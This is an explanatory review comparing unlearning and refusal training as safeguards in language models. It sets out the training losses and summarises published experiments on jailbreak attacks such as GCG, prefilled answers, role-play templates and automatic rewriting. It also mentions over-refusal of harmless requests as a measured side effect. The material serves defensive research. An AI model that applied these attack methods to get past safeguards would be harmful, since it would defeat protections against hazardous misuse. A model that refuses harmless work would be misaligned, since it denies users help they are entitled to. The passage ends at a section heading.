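# Whether unlearning resists prompt attacks better than refusal training

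## How the two safeguards work and how their resistance is measured

Large language models learn some dangerous information from their training text. A model that can tutor a biology student may also have learned facts that would help someone build a pathogen. Developers can try to keep such facts from users with two kinds of further training after the main training. Refusal training trains the model to decline harmful requests, without aiming to remove any knowledge. Unlearning aims to remove the chosen knowledge and keep the rest.

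Refusal training is the usual safeguard, but researchers keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations that get a safeguarded model to give what its training taught it to withhold. Unlearning seemed to avoid this problem by removing the hazardous knowledge itself. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without this knowledge cannot pass it on, even after a successful jailbreak. Their argument depends on the knowledge actually being gone. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked whether unlearning really removes knowledge or only obscures it, much as refusal training does. Researchers have reached different conclusions, partly because they built their tests differently.

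### What each safeguard changes

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot on a model whose training text included a detective novel with four suspects, and the publisher does not want it to name the murderer. In refusal training, a developer collects questions about the ending, pairs each with a refusal and trains the model on the pairs. The chatbot then declines when a reader asks who did it. But the name is still in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a reader who asks for a summary of the last chapter, or for what became of each character, may well get it.

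A developer who chooses unlearning wants the model to behave as if it had never been trained on the book. Such a model could only guess, so it would name the right suspect about one time in four, and rephrasing the question would not improve its odds. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the target as a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forget set, which is the data whose knowledge should be removed. The retain set is the data whose knowledge should stay, and here it would include the same author's other novels. Full retraining usually takes too much computation, so practical methods start from the model trained on the book and try to approximate the retrained one.

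Training may stop the usual question from producing the name without removing the name from the model. On ordinary questions, such a model would look the same as one that had forgotten the name. Researchers have to attack the models to tell them apart, which is why so much of the debate about unlearning is about attacks.

### Losses that act on answers

A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from the behaviour a developer wants, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Let $x$ be a question and $y$ an answer. For a harmful question, $y_s$ is a refusal and $y_h$ is the harmful answer. The model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model made before safeguard training. $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$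 is an average over the set written beneath it. The developer chooses a positive number $\alpha$ to balance one term of a loss against another.

The simplest form of refusal training is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, on harmful questions and refusals. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f} \log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{D_r} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

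The first term shrinks as refusals become more likely, and the second keeps the model giving helpful answers to harmless questions. Neither term includes the harmful answer $y_h$. Its probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible answers to a question sum to one, so a more likely refusal leaves less probability for the other answers. This indirect effect may disappear when an attacker disguises the question so that the model no longer treats it as harmful.

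Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, does bring the harmful answer in. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it to fit models to human preferences of any kind, and safety researchers use it by making the refusal the preferred answer. Let $r_s = \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed the refusal's probability, and let $r_h$ be the same factor for the harmful answer. Then

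$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f} \log \sigma\big(\beta \log r_s - \beta \log r_h\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from its frozen copy. (The original formula has no $1/\beta$ in front, which changes only the scale.) Each training step makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, and the steps are larger for pairs where the model still ranks the harmful answer above the refusal. Safety researchers often add the retain term from the SFT loss.

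Łucki and colleagues had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from scientific papers on hazardous topics. They labeled the correct option as the rejected answer and one of 80 stock refusals as the preferred answer. For questions on harmless topics, they swapped the labels.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that training has made the harmful answer less likely. Making the refusal ten times likelier without changing the probability of the harmful answer gives the same loss as making the harmful answer ten times less likely without changing the probability of the refusal. In experiments by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, a small $\beta$ reduced the probability of harmful answers far more than a large one did, and they count DPO with a small $\beta$ as unlearning.

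Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, goes by the name of unlearning from the start. To get it, Zhang, Lin and colleagues treat each item in the forget set as a rejected answer with no preferred partner. Cross out $\beta \log r_s$ in the DPO loss and what remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f} \log \sigma\big(-\beta \log r_h\big) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f} \log\big(1 + r_h^{\,\beta}\big).$$

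The only other change is the constant in front, so a standard refusal method and a standard unlearning method can differ mainly by one term in the loss. DPO requires the developer to specify what the model should say instead of the harmful answer. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that NPO does not require this.

The 2 in front of the NPO loss makes its gradient initially match that of gradient ascent, an older method that runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. Gradient ascent's loss has no lower bound, so it keeps pushing an answer's probability down just as hard after the model has stopped giving that answer, and the model soon produces gibberish on everything. Differentiating the NPO loss gives the same gradient multiplied by $2r_h^{\,\beta}/(1+r_h^{\,\beta})$, which equals 1 at the start, when $r_h$ is 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the multiplier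 is about 0.02 by the time the answer has dropped to a hundredth of its old probability, so further training barely lowers it.

This brake is not always enough. In pilot runs on a field as broad as hazardous biology, Łucki and colleagues saw plain NPO wreck the model anyway, and they added a retain term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO+RT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

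NPO does not specify how the model should respond to the forbidden question. Zhang, Yang and colleagues addressed this by adding the refusal term from SFT to an NPO-style loss with a retain term, and they named the result Safe Unlearning. Like DPO, it trains the model both away from the harmful answer and towards a refusal, but in Safe Unlearning, making the refusal more likely cannot compensate for leaving the harmful answer as likely as before. A method's name is not a reliable guide to whether training has made $y_h$ less likely.

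### Losses that act on activations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, leaves answers alone and works inside the network. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer takes as input. Call the activations for token $t$ at one chosen layer $M_\theta(t)$, and call them $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ in the frozen copy. Let $L_x$ be the number of tokens in a text $x$, let $u$ be a random vector that stays fixed throughout training, and let $c$ be a number that sets its length. In the form that Łucki and colleagues give,

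$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f} \frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r} \frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector. On hazardous text the first term drives the activations towards the same meaningless point, whatever the text says. The second holds them still on everything else.

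This loss doesn't require questions or answers, so the forget set can consist of raw documents such as research papers. Li and colleagues describe a similar method called CUT, which pushes activations from those of an expert towards those of a novice instead of towards noise. Both methods alter the input to later layers when the subject comes up, and under RMU the model usually produces gibberish. Łucki and colleagues found that keywords strongly trigger RMU, which then distorts every token that follows in the prompt. People worry about this loss because a network could make it small by learning to detect the topic and inject noise, leaving the stored facts untouched.

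Circuit breakers, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, grew out of RMU. Here training pushes the activations on harmful answers away from their own original direction, with no random target. The main version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}} = c_s \max\!\big(0,\ \cos(M_{\text{ref}}(y_h), M_\theta(y_h))\big) \;+\; c_r\, \lVert M_{\text{ref}}(y) - M_\theta(y) \rVert,$$

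where $M$ now stands for the activations on a whole answer and $y$ comes from the retain set. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles; the maximum with zero stops the training from pushing further than a right angle. The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ shift as training goes on. At first nearly all the weight lies on breaking the harmful direction, and by the end the two terms count equally. Zou and colleagues tried a random target as well and found that it needed a lot of tuning.

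Circuit-breaker training can be closely tied to refusals. A model that already refuses well never reaches the harmful answer, so for such models the researchers removed the harmful requests from the circuit-breaker data and kept only the answers. They also added refusals to the retain set, so that the model would keep refusing and the circuit breaker would act once an attacker had got past those refusals.

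Researchers differ on whether to classify circuit breakers as unlearning. Zou and colleagues present them as an alternative to refusal training and describe them as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output. Zhang, Yang and colleagues classify them as unlearning because they make harmful answers far less probable. Łucki and colleagues discuss them under safety training. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, put them in both categories. They list circuit breakers that they trained on biology papers among unlearning methods, and a circuit-breaker model released by others among models tuned to refuse.

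This last arrangement uses the same loss in both cases, but on different data. The loss targets a body of knowledge when applied to papers about pathogens, and a kind of behaviour when applied to a broad collection of harmful replies. Moving circuit breakers from one category to the other can change the number of wins counted for unlearning, so it is safer to report them by name and put them in neither.

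### Classes of prompt attack and the access they need

An attacker who can only type has several options, and others open up with access to the model's weights.

| Class of attack | What the attacker changes | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The phrasing, language or encoding of the request | Sending text |
| Added context | The text around the request, such as background or other questions with answers | Sending text |
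| Role-play template | The setting, through a ready-made frame that casts the model as a character | Sending text |
| Automatic rewriting | The phrasing, which a second model revises after each failed reply | Sending text many times |
| Gradient-optimised string | A string, often unreadable, that goes into the prompt | Weights of the target, or of another model if the string carries over |
| Prefilled answer | The first words of the model's own reply | Weights, or a service that lets users begin the reply |
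| Multi-turn conversation | The order and pace of requests over several messages | Sending text over several turns |

The best-known string optimiser is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It uses the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output, to search for a string that makes the wanted reply more likely. Finding the string requires access to the model's weights, but using it requires only the ability to send the model text. GCG is therefore a direct danger for a model that anyone can download. If users can reach a model only through a company's service, the attacker has to find the string on another model and hope that it still works. Li and colleagues had this second situation in mind for unlearning, where users see the output text and perhaps the probabilities behind it, but no activations.

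Researchers also attack models by altering their activations or weights. Che and colleagues call this model tampering and compare six such attacks with five that work through the input. Tampering can reveal whether knowledge remains in a model, but ordinary chat users can't do it.

The word "adaptive" causes some confusion because it has two senses. Zhang, Yang and colleagues apply it to any attack that improves through feedback from the target, including GCG. Łucki and colleagues follow the older sense from computer security, in which an attack is adaptive when its designer has studied the particular defence and modified the attack to suit. The second sense is more useful here because GCG's designers built it to overcome refusals, and the unmodified version doesn't account for a safeguard that adds large amounts of noise to the network.

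Optimised strings can also make multiple-choice results misleading. A search with enough freedom can find a string that makes the model output "B" whatever the question. An attacker who already knows that B is correct learns nothing about the model from that output. Che and colleagues guard against this by optimising one string to work across all questions. Łucki and colleagues likewise built theirs on six questions and then measured accuracy on the whole benchmark.

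### Two yardsticks

Most jailbreak studies report an attack success rate: the share of harmful requests that a judge rates as answered under attack. The requests often come from HarmBench, a benchmark with standard attacks and a judge model of its own. That judge is a classifier with a published accuracy of about 94.5%, which sounds comfortable, but an overall accuracy can hide a good deal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out how much. Say an attack truly succeeds on a share $p$ of requests. The judge recognises a share $T$ of the real successes and wrongly passes a share $F$ of the failures. The rate it reports will on average be

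$$T\,p + F\,(1-p).$$

If $T$ and $F$ differ between two equally safe models, the models will appear to differ in safety. In one example, the attack actually succeeds half the time on both models and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported success rates are 46% and 60%.

Unlearning seems likely to produce this sort of lopsided error. A failed attack on a refusal-trained model usually ends in an easily recognised refusal, but a failed attack on an unlearned model may end in nonsense or a fluent wrong answer. If the publisher's chatbot, under attack, confidently names the wrong suspect, a judge that checks only whether the chatbot complied with the request will record a success. Chouldechova and colleagues point to earlier work in which common judges counted invented answers as successes, and Łucki and colleagues saw attacked RMU models give confident answers that were often incorrect.

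The choice of requests can also make results harder to interpret. Some requests ask for technical knowledge, while others mainly ask for willingness, such as a request for an insulting post about some group. Any fluent writer could produce such a post, so unlearning has little to remove. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use "harmful knowledge" broadly enough to cover a racist joke, so their success rates measure more than whether a model has lost dangerous facts. Some request lists also include prompts that are not clearly forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected one well-known set of 160 supposedly forbidden prompts and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activity clearly broke OpenAI's rules.

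The other measure is accuracy on multiple-choice questions, nearly always those of WMDP, a benchmark that Li and colleagues built as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Publishing truly dangerous questions would itself be dangerous, so theirs cover precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. To score a model, a researcher compares the probabilities it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest as its answer. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the test can detect knowledge even in a model that would refuse to answer in words.

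A low score before an attack is weak evidence that knowledge has been removed, whichever safeguard produced it. In the DPO training of Łucki and colleagues, the rejected answers began with the correct letter, so training made the model less likely to choose that letter on the test. Accuracy fell almost to chance, yet later attacks could partly restore the model's knowledge. High scores also have limits, because a model can know the facts but lack the reasoning to combine them into a plan, as Li and colleagues warn. Łucki and colleagues also found that attacks could restore most of an RMU model's accuracy without necessarily restoring its ability to hold a conversation.

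### Recovered share

Raw accuracies are hard to compare when safeguards start from different levels. The recovered share puts them on a common scale:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{attacked} - \text{defended}}{\text{original} - \text{defended}}.$$

Suppose a model answers 64% of hazardous questions correctly, a safeguard lowers that to 30%, and an attack raises it to 47%. The safeguard lowered accuracy by 34 points and the attack restored 17 of them, so the recovered share is one half. The share is zero if the attack restores none of the lost accuracy and one if it restores all of it.

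The recovered share should be reported alongside the raw accuracies. If a weak safeguard lowers accuracy from 64% to 60% and an attack raises it to 61%, the recovered share is only a quarter, even though the model still answers almost as many questions correctly as it did before the safeguard. The share is also unstable when the safeguard lowers accuracy only slightly, because chance variation of a point or two is then large relative to the drop. Łucki and colleagues therefore focus on biology, where the drop is much larger than in cybersecurity. An attack may also raise the accuracy of a model that never had a safeguard. The best input attack of Che and colleagues raised their unmodified model's accuracy from 70% to 75%, so some apparent recovery may come from the attack helping the model with the test.

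The unlearning score of Che and colleagues measures how well a safeguard works before any attack. It is the drop in hazardous accuracy minus the loss of general ability, divided by the gap between the original accuracy and chance. In the invented case, with 4 points of general ability lost, the score is $(34-4)/(64-25)$, or about 0.77. A safeguard can score well on this measure and still have a recovered share near one.

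### What a fair comparison needs

Both safeguards should start from the same base model, and that model's earlier training matters. Most public chat models already have refusal training. If researchers apply unlearning to one of them, the model has two safeguards, and its resistance to attacks can't be credited to unlearning alone. Zou and colleagues likewise compare refusal-trained models with the same models after adding circuit breakers, which measures what circuit breakers add to refusal training.

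The training data should also match. General refusal training covers every kind of harmful request, while unlearning usually targets one or two subjects, so an advantage for unlearning may only reflect its narrower focus. To avoid this, Łucki and colleagues trained their DPO model on the same subjects as the unlearning data. The match is good but imperfect, because they used a public RMU model that its developers had trained on documents, while the DPO model was trained on questions and answers.

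Comparisons of safeguards most often go wrong on attack effort, so they have to count tries the same way on both sides. If a plain request succeeds one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent tries is $1-(1-0.01)^k$, which is 98% for 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that counted the best of 392 replies per request for one attack but only one reply for GCG, and then declared the first attack stronger. They also sent Llama 2 a set of unaltered requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies vary a lot, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests.

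Testers can put equal effort into attacking each safeguard without using the same attack. Standard GCG is suited to attacking refusals, but the noise that RMU injects disrupts its search. Łucki and colleagues warn that GCG can therefore make noise-based unlearning look stronger than it is. It is fairer to give the attacker the same access, time and freedom to adapt against each safeguard, though this is harder than running the same program on both because skill and patience are difficult to hold constant.

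The formula for judge error shows that using the same judge throughout is not enough. Evaluators have to check the judge's mistakes separately for each safeguard and each attack, because strings that confuse a model may produce more of the invented answers that judges misgrade.

Finally, the two models should be about equally useful after the safeguards are added, because a model that answers "I don't know" to everything resists all attacks but is useless. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) proposes a way to make unlearned models comparable. It blends each unlearned model's weights with those of the original, using as much of the unlearned model as possible while preserving a set share of the original performance on other material. It then compares how much each unlearning method has removed. Most comparisons with refusal training have no such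 step. The three safeguarded models of Łucki and colleagues scored from about 50% to 57% on MMLU, a general knowledge test in 57 subjects, while the original model scored 58%.

Equal MMLU scores would not capture all the damage, because the two safeguards tend to cause different kinds. Refusal training can lead to over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that look harmful, and a multiple-choice exam does not detect this. Zhang, Yang and colleagues test for it separately with 250 harmless questions written to sound dangerous. Unlearning can also remove boundary knowledge, which is safe material closely related to the material being removed, such as introductory virology when the target is the engineering of pathogens. Because MMLU averages over 57 subjects, a severe loss in one barely changes the score.

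## Developers' own tests and the first claims of resistance, 2023 to 2024

The first claims that unlearning resists attack came from the researchers who developed the methods. They published between October 2023 and June 2024 and used open models that are now old. Their tests met few of the conditions for a fair comparison.

### The argument for removal

A model trained to refuse, like the publisher's chatbot that won't name the murderer, declines only questions that resemble the ones it learned to decline. An attacker can avoid triggering the refusal by rewording the question, and there is no end to the ways of doing so. Developers can add each successful rewording to the training data, but attackers will find new ones. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Eraser*, called this an "endless cat-and-mouse game" and blamed it on the harmful knowledge that stays in the model through every round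 of training.

Once the knowledge is gone, wording stops mattering. An attacker may still talk the chatbot into cooperating, but will get only a guess.

This argument holds only if training has removed the knowledge. If it hasn't, some mechanism in the unlearned model must still determine when to withhold the knowledge, and an attacker can try to get a disguised question past that too. Training must also remove whatever the model could use to work out the answer, since a chatbot that has lost the murderer's name but retains every clue might still identify the murderer.

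Zou and colleagues made a different argument for circuit breakers, which doesn't require removing the knowledge from the model. They reasoned that harmful answers form a much better-defined set than the endless variety of requests that can prompt them. Whatever the prompt, the model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, so a safeguard that acts on those states should stop even attacks nobody has invented yet. They called the method "attack-agnostic" for this reason. The argument's weak point is its assumption that every route to a harmful answer runs through activations that the training has covered.

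### Tests on plain questions

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) presents unlearning mainly as a less resource-intensive substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rather than as a defence against jailbreaks. RLHF uses people's judgments of answers to train a reward model, then trains the language model to score well on it. It needs examples of good answers, which people often have to write, whereas unlearning needs only bad ones.

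Their method runs gradient ascent on harmful answers while keeping the model's responses to normal questions close to the original's. One variant also trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful questions, and another trains it to give a stock refusal. They compared these with RLHF on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using 200 harmful questions from the training data and 200 new ones. Diversity in the table is the share of distinct tokens in the replies to the new questions.

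| Version of OPT-1.3B | Harmful replies, training questions | Harmful replies, new questions | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 53% | 0.80 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34% | 38% | 0.81 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent with irrelevant answers | 6% | 7% | 0.82 |
| Gradient ascent with a stock refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.82 |

Yao and colleagues concluded that unlearning could beat RLHF with about 2% of the computing time. The time saving is impressive, but it is less clear that unlearning performed better. Plain gradient ascent got its low score largely by producing blank space and nonsense. The variant with irrelevant answers kept its replies varied and roughly tied with RLHF, since the gap between 7% and 7.5% on the new questions is a single reply. The stock-refusal variant did better, but it combines unlearning with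 refusal training. The supervised fine-tuning in the table was the first stage of the RLHF pipeline, so its poor result is weak evidence about training aimed specifically at refusals.

The experiment tested the models only on open requests for harmful content, without any attacks. The new questions came from the same collection as the old ones.

There are also signs that the method worked partly by teaching the model to recognise certain prompts. In a companion experiment on misleading questions, Yao and colleagues explained that the model only has to learn which questions to answer and which to leave alone. They also warned that if the forget set and the normal data look different, a model may rely on the format of the prompt. A model that relies on either cue has the same weakness as one trained to refuse. However, their aim was mainly to stop the bad behaviour rather than to remove knowledge,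 and they did not require the unlearned model to match one retrained without the data.

Li and colleagues tried to remove knowledge from three open chat models by applying RMU. They measured accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions of WMDP, where random guessing would score 25%, and on the general test MMLU.

| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
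|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7%, 31.2% | 44.0%, 28.2% | 58.1%, 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3%, 30.7% | 49.7%, 29.0% | 72.6%, 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8%, 34.0% | 52.0%, 30.8% | 68.2%, 67.1% |

Other unlearning methods did far worse. On Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues' adaptation of the method from Yao and colleagues left biology accuracy at 59.5% and lowered the MMLU score to 44.7%. RMU also did damage that the MMLU average doesn't show. It cut Yi-34B's score on MMLU's virology questions from 57.2% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing.

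One check suggests that RMU affected the model's answers on the subject in general, not just on the benchmark. While writing WMDP, the researchers had set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public questions before RMU, and its scores on both sets fell to about the same level afterwards.

A model could retain the answers and still score poorly because it fails to output them. To test for this, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct option from a model's activations, on half the questions and tested them on the other half, layer by layer. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the researchers took this as evidence that RMU does more than hide knowledge superficially. The result is evidence against hiding that leaves the answers easy to read from the activations.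 But RMU works by distorting activations, so the probes could have failed because the distortion obscured the answers, even if the facts remained in the weights.

### Tests with stock attacks

Li and colleagues then tried GCG, an automated search for a string that makes a model comply, on Yi-34B. They used two questions, one from biology and one from cybersecurity, both reworded slightly so that the original chat model refused them. They also dropped the multiple-choice options, because GCG needs a longer target answer. The search succeeded in under 50 steps against the original model. After 2,500 steps against the RMU version, which took over seven hours on an A100 graphics processor, the model still produced gibberish.

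The difference in effort is large, but the experiment used only two questions. If GCG could break the RMU model on a share $q$ of hazardous questions, and the two were drawn at random, both attempts would fail with probability $(1-q)^2$, which is still 5% when $q$ is about 0.78. The researchers called the experiment qualitative. Li and colleagues were much less guarded in a summary for general readers, which covered the earlier method CUT and reported that even jailbreaking failed to bring out hazardous information.

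The original Yi-34B chat model, which Li and colleagues used for comparison, refused both questions when asked plainly, so it had some general refusal training. They did not train it further to refuse questions on biology or cybersecurity, and they did not test the attack on any model trained that way. Since they applied RMU to this same chat model, the test shows what RMU added to ordinary refusal training on two questions, but not whether RMU would beat refusal training aimed at the same subjects.

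Li and colleagues raised the main doubt about their own method, which changed only three layers of each network. They wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Their work on CUT also suggested this, because its effect came from making the activations larger rather than from steering them towards those of a novice. In a further test on Mistral-7B, with the early version of the method, fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the lost accuracy. That result is ambiguous, because the forget set could have taught the material afresh. The researchers also considered such fine-tuning outside the threat they were addressing, since a company that serves a closed model can unlearn just before release.

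Lu and colleagues ran a broader test that included a model trained to refuse. They began with the 7B chat version of Llama 2, which already declined plain harmful requests, and took harmful answers from an uncensored public model. Their method, Eraser, runs gradient ascent on these answers, with random text around each question to imitate a jailbreak, and stops the ascent at a set threshold. Another part of the loss preserves harmless facts about the things the answers mention. Ascent alone had damaged such facts. After unlearning bomb-making, for example, the model could no longer list the ordinary uses of a chemical also found in fertiliser. The last part of the loss preserves the original model's refusals.

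To build a refusal-trained model for comparison, Lu and colleagues attacked the base model with a role-play template, a genetic search over whole prompts and GCG, then trained it to refuse the prompts that had worked. They left a fourth attack, which rewrites requests to be persuasive, out of this training so that they could test the model on an attack it had not been trained on. They also compared their method with that of Yao and colleagues and with a form of adversarial training, which trains a model to refuse under simulated attack.

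Lu and colleagues then tested all the models on 520 harmful requests and 417 rewordings of the topics in them. For the persuasive attack, only the most harmful of five replies counted. GPT-3.5 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and anything above 2 counted as a successful jailbreak. They reported that Eraser greatly reduced the attacks' success without hurting general ability, while the other training methods did hurt it.

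This was a more serious comparison than a single GCG run, but it could not isolate the effect of removing knowledge. Eraser had trained on the same 520 requests, and the rewordings introduced no new topics. Eraser was also designed to keep the refusals of a well-aligned model, so an attack may have failed because of missing knowledge, a refusal, or both.

Zou and colleagues published the largest set of attacks. They added circuit breakers to two refusal-trained models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and measured attack success rates on HarmBench requests. They also tested a version of Mistral that HarmBench's creators had trained specifically to withstand GCG. The last row is a simple average over all seven of their prompt attacks, including two that don't have their own rows.

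| Attack | Mistral, refusal-trained | Mistral, trained against GCG | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3, refusal-trained | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
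| Other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilled answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average of seven prompt attacks | 77.7% | 31.9% | 10.1% | 28.1% | 2.7% |

The prefilled answers are the best evidence for the idea behind circuit breakers, because the model takes over after the point at which it would normally refuse. Refusal-trained Llama 3 completed 84.9% of these harmful answers, compared with 3.3% with circuit breakers. The specially trained Mistral shows just as clearly that a defense against one attack can fail against another. It resisted GCG better than circuit breakers did, but complied with nearly 60% of requests when a second model rewrote them.

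Mistral was a weak baseline, though, because its refusal-trained version answered more than half of the harmful requests with no attack at all. Much of the improvement therefore came from stopping replies that good refusal training should have stopped. Llama 3 is the fairer baseline, and its gain was still large. Circuit breakers barely lowered either model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10. Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3 from 8.05 to 8.00. Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls on activations, and no prompt attack in their set succeeded against it.

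### What a failed stock attack can show

A stock attack that succeeds exposes a real weakness, whoever runs it. If the attack fails in a developer's test, people who reuse it with about the same effort will probably fail too. That protection is useful because many would-be attackers reuse stock attacks. But the failure doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, since the attack could have failed for other reasons.

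Lu and colleagues found by accident that unlearning on random data made a model resist jailbreaks well but damaged its general ability. A low attack success rate therefore can't show that unlearning removed the forbidden knowledge unless the model remains competent at everything else, including closely related subjects.

An attack may also fail because it doesn't suit its target. GCG may have failed against RMU for this reason, given the noise that RMU adds. Familiar attacks can also become less effective over time. In tests by Zou and colleagues, hand-written jailbreaks succeeded against refusal-trained Llama 3 on 8.3% of requests, while plain requests succeeded 12.4% of the time. Testing with those jailbreaks alone would have made Llama 3 look safer than it was, since prefilled answers succeeded against the same model most of the time.

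Developers also decide which attacks to run and when to stop improving the safeguard. Zou and colleagues described their attacks as unseen and did not use them in circuit-breaker training. But they chose the training settings by checking results on ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, so the final test was not entirely independent of the attacks used to choose those settings.

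## Experiments that train both safeguards and use standard jailbreaks

Most of the developers' early tests either had no refusal-trained model for comparison or had one trained on different data. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues used the same requests and starting models to train both kinds of safeguard, then ran the same attacks on all the resulting models. Unlearning resisted the attacks far better than SFT, but its advantage over refusal training as a whole is less clear because DPO did just as well at one setting.

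### A test on unseen requests

The researchers trained on 100 of HarmBench's 200 standard harmful requests and kept the other 100 for testing. For each training request, an uncensored version of Llama 3 wrote a harmful answer and GPT-4o wrote a refusal, and the researchers checked both by hand. They added 1,000 ordinary dialogues as a retain set and left jailbreaks out of the training data.

The researchers started with the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which already refuse some harmful requests. As a baseline, they fine-tuned each model on the ordinary dialogues alone, and they warn that this may have weakened its existing refusals.

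They then sent the test requests in six conditions: plain, inside ten hand-written templates, under three automatic attacks, and with the start of a harmful answer filled in. The automatic attacks were GCG, AutoDAN (a genetic search that evolves whole readable prompts) and PAIR (in which a second model keeps rewriting the request). The researchers did not adapt these attacks to particular safeguards. HarmBench's classifier judged the replies. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 on the 100 unseen requests.

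| Added training | Teaches refusals? | Acts against harmful answers? | Plain | Templates | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialogues only | No | No | 25% | 67.8% | 91% | 73% | 80% | 87% |
| SFT | Yes | No | 17% | 54.3% | 78% | 68% | 69% | 88% |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | Yes | Weakly | 0% | 24.1% | 42% | 34% | 48% | 12% |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | Yes | Strongly | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 0% |
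| RMU | No | Yes | 0% | 0.5% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| Circuit breakers | No | Yes | 0% | 3.9% | 4% | 3% | 7% | 0% |
| Safe Unlearning | Yes | Yes | 0% | 0.8% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 0% |

SFT barely helped, lowering GCG's success rate from 73% to 68% and doing nothing against prefilled answers. The results in the last four rows are so close that their order means little. With 100 requests and a true success rate of 15%, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so the gap between 14% and 15% under PAIR is well within sampling error.

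The gap between SFT and Safe Unlearning also appeared in other models. On Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, GCG succeeded on 62% to 64% of requests after SFT and on 1% to 5% after Safe Unlearning. Results on Mistral were much the same, except that PAIR succeeded on 52% of requests after RMU, compared with 41% after DPO with a large $\beta$.

The SFT model was a weak representative of refusal training, though. It was trained on only 100 harmful requests, all plainly worded, and then tested on disguised ones. A company training a model to refuse would normally use far more examples and include known jailbreaks. The unlearning methods did well against the disguised requests after training on the same 100, which is impressive, but this doesn't show how well SFT would do with better data.

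### What the size of beta changes

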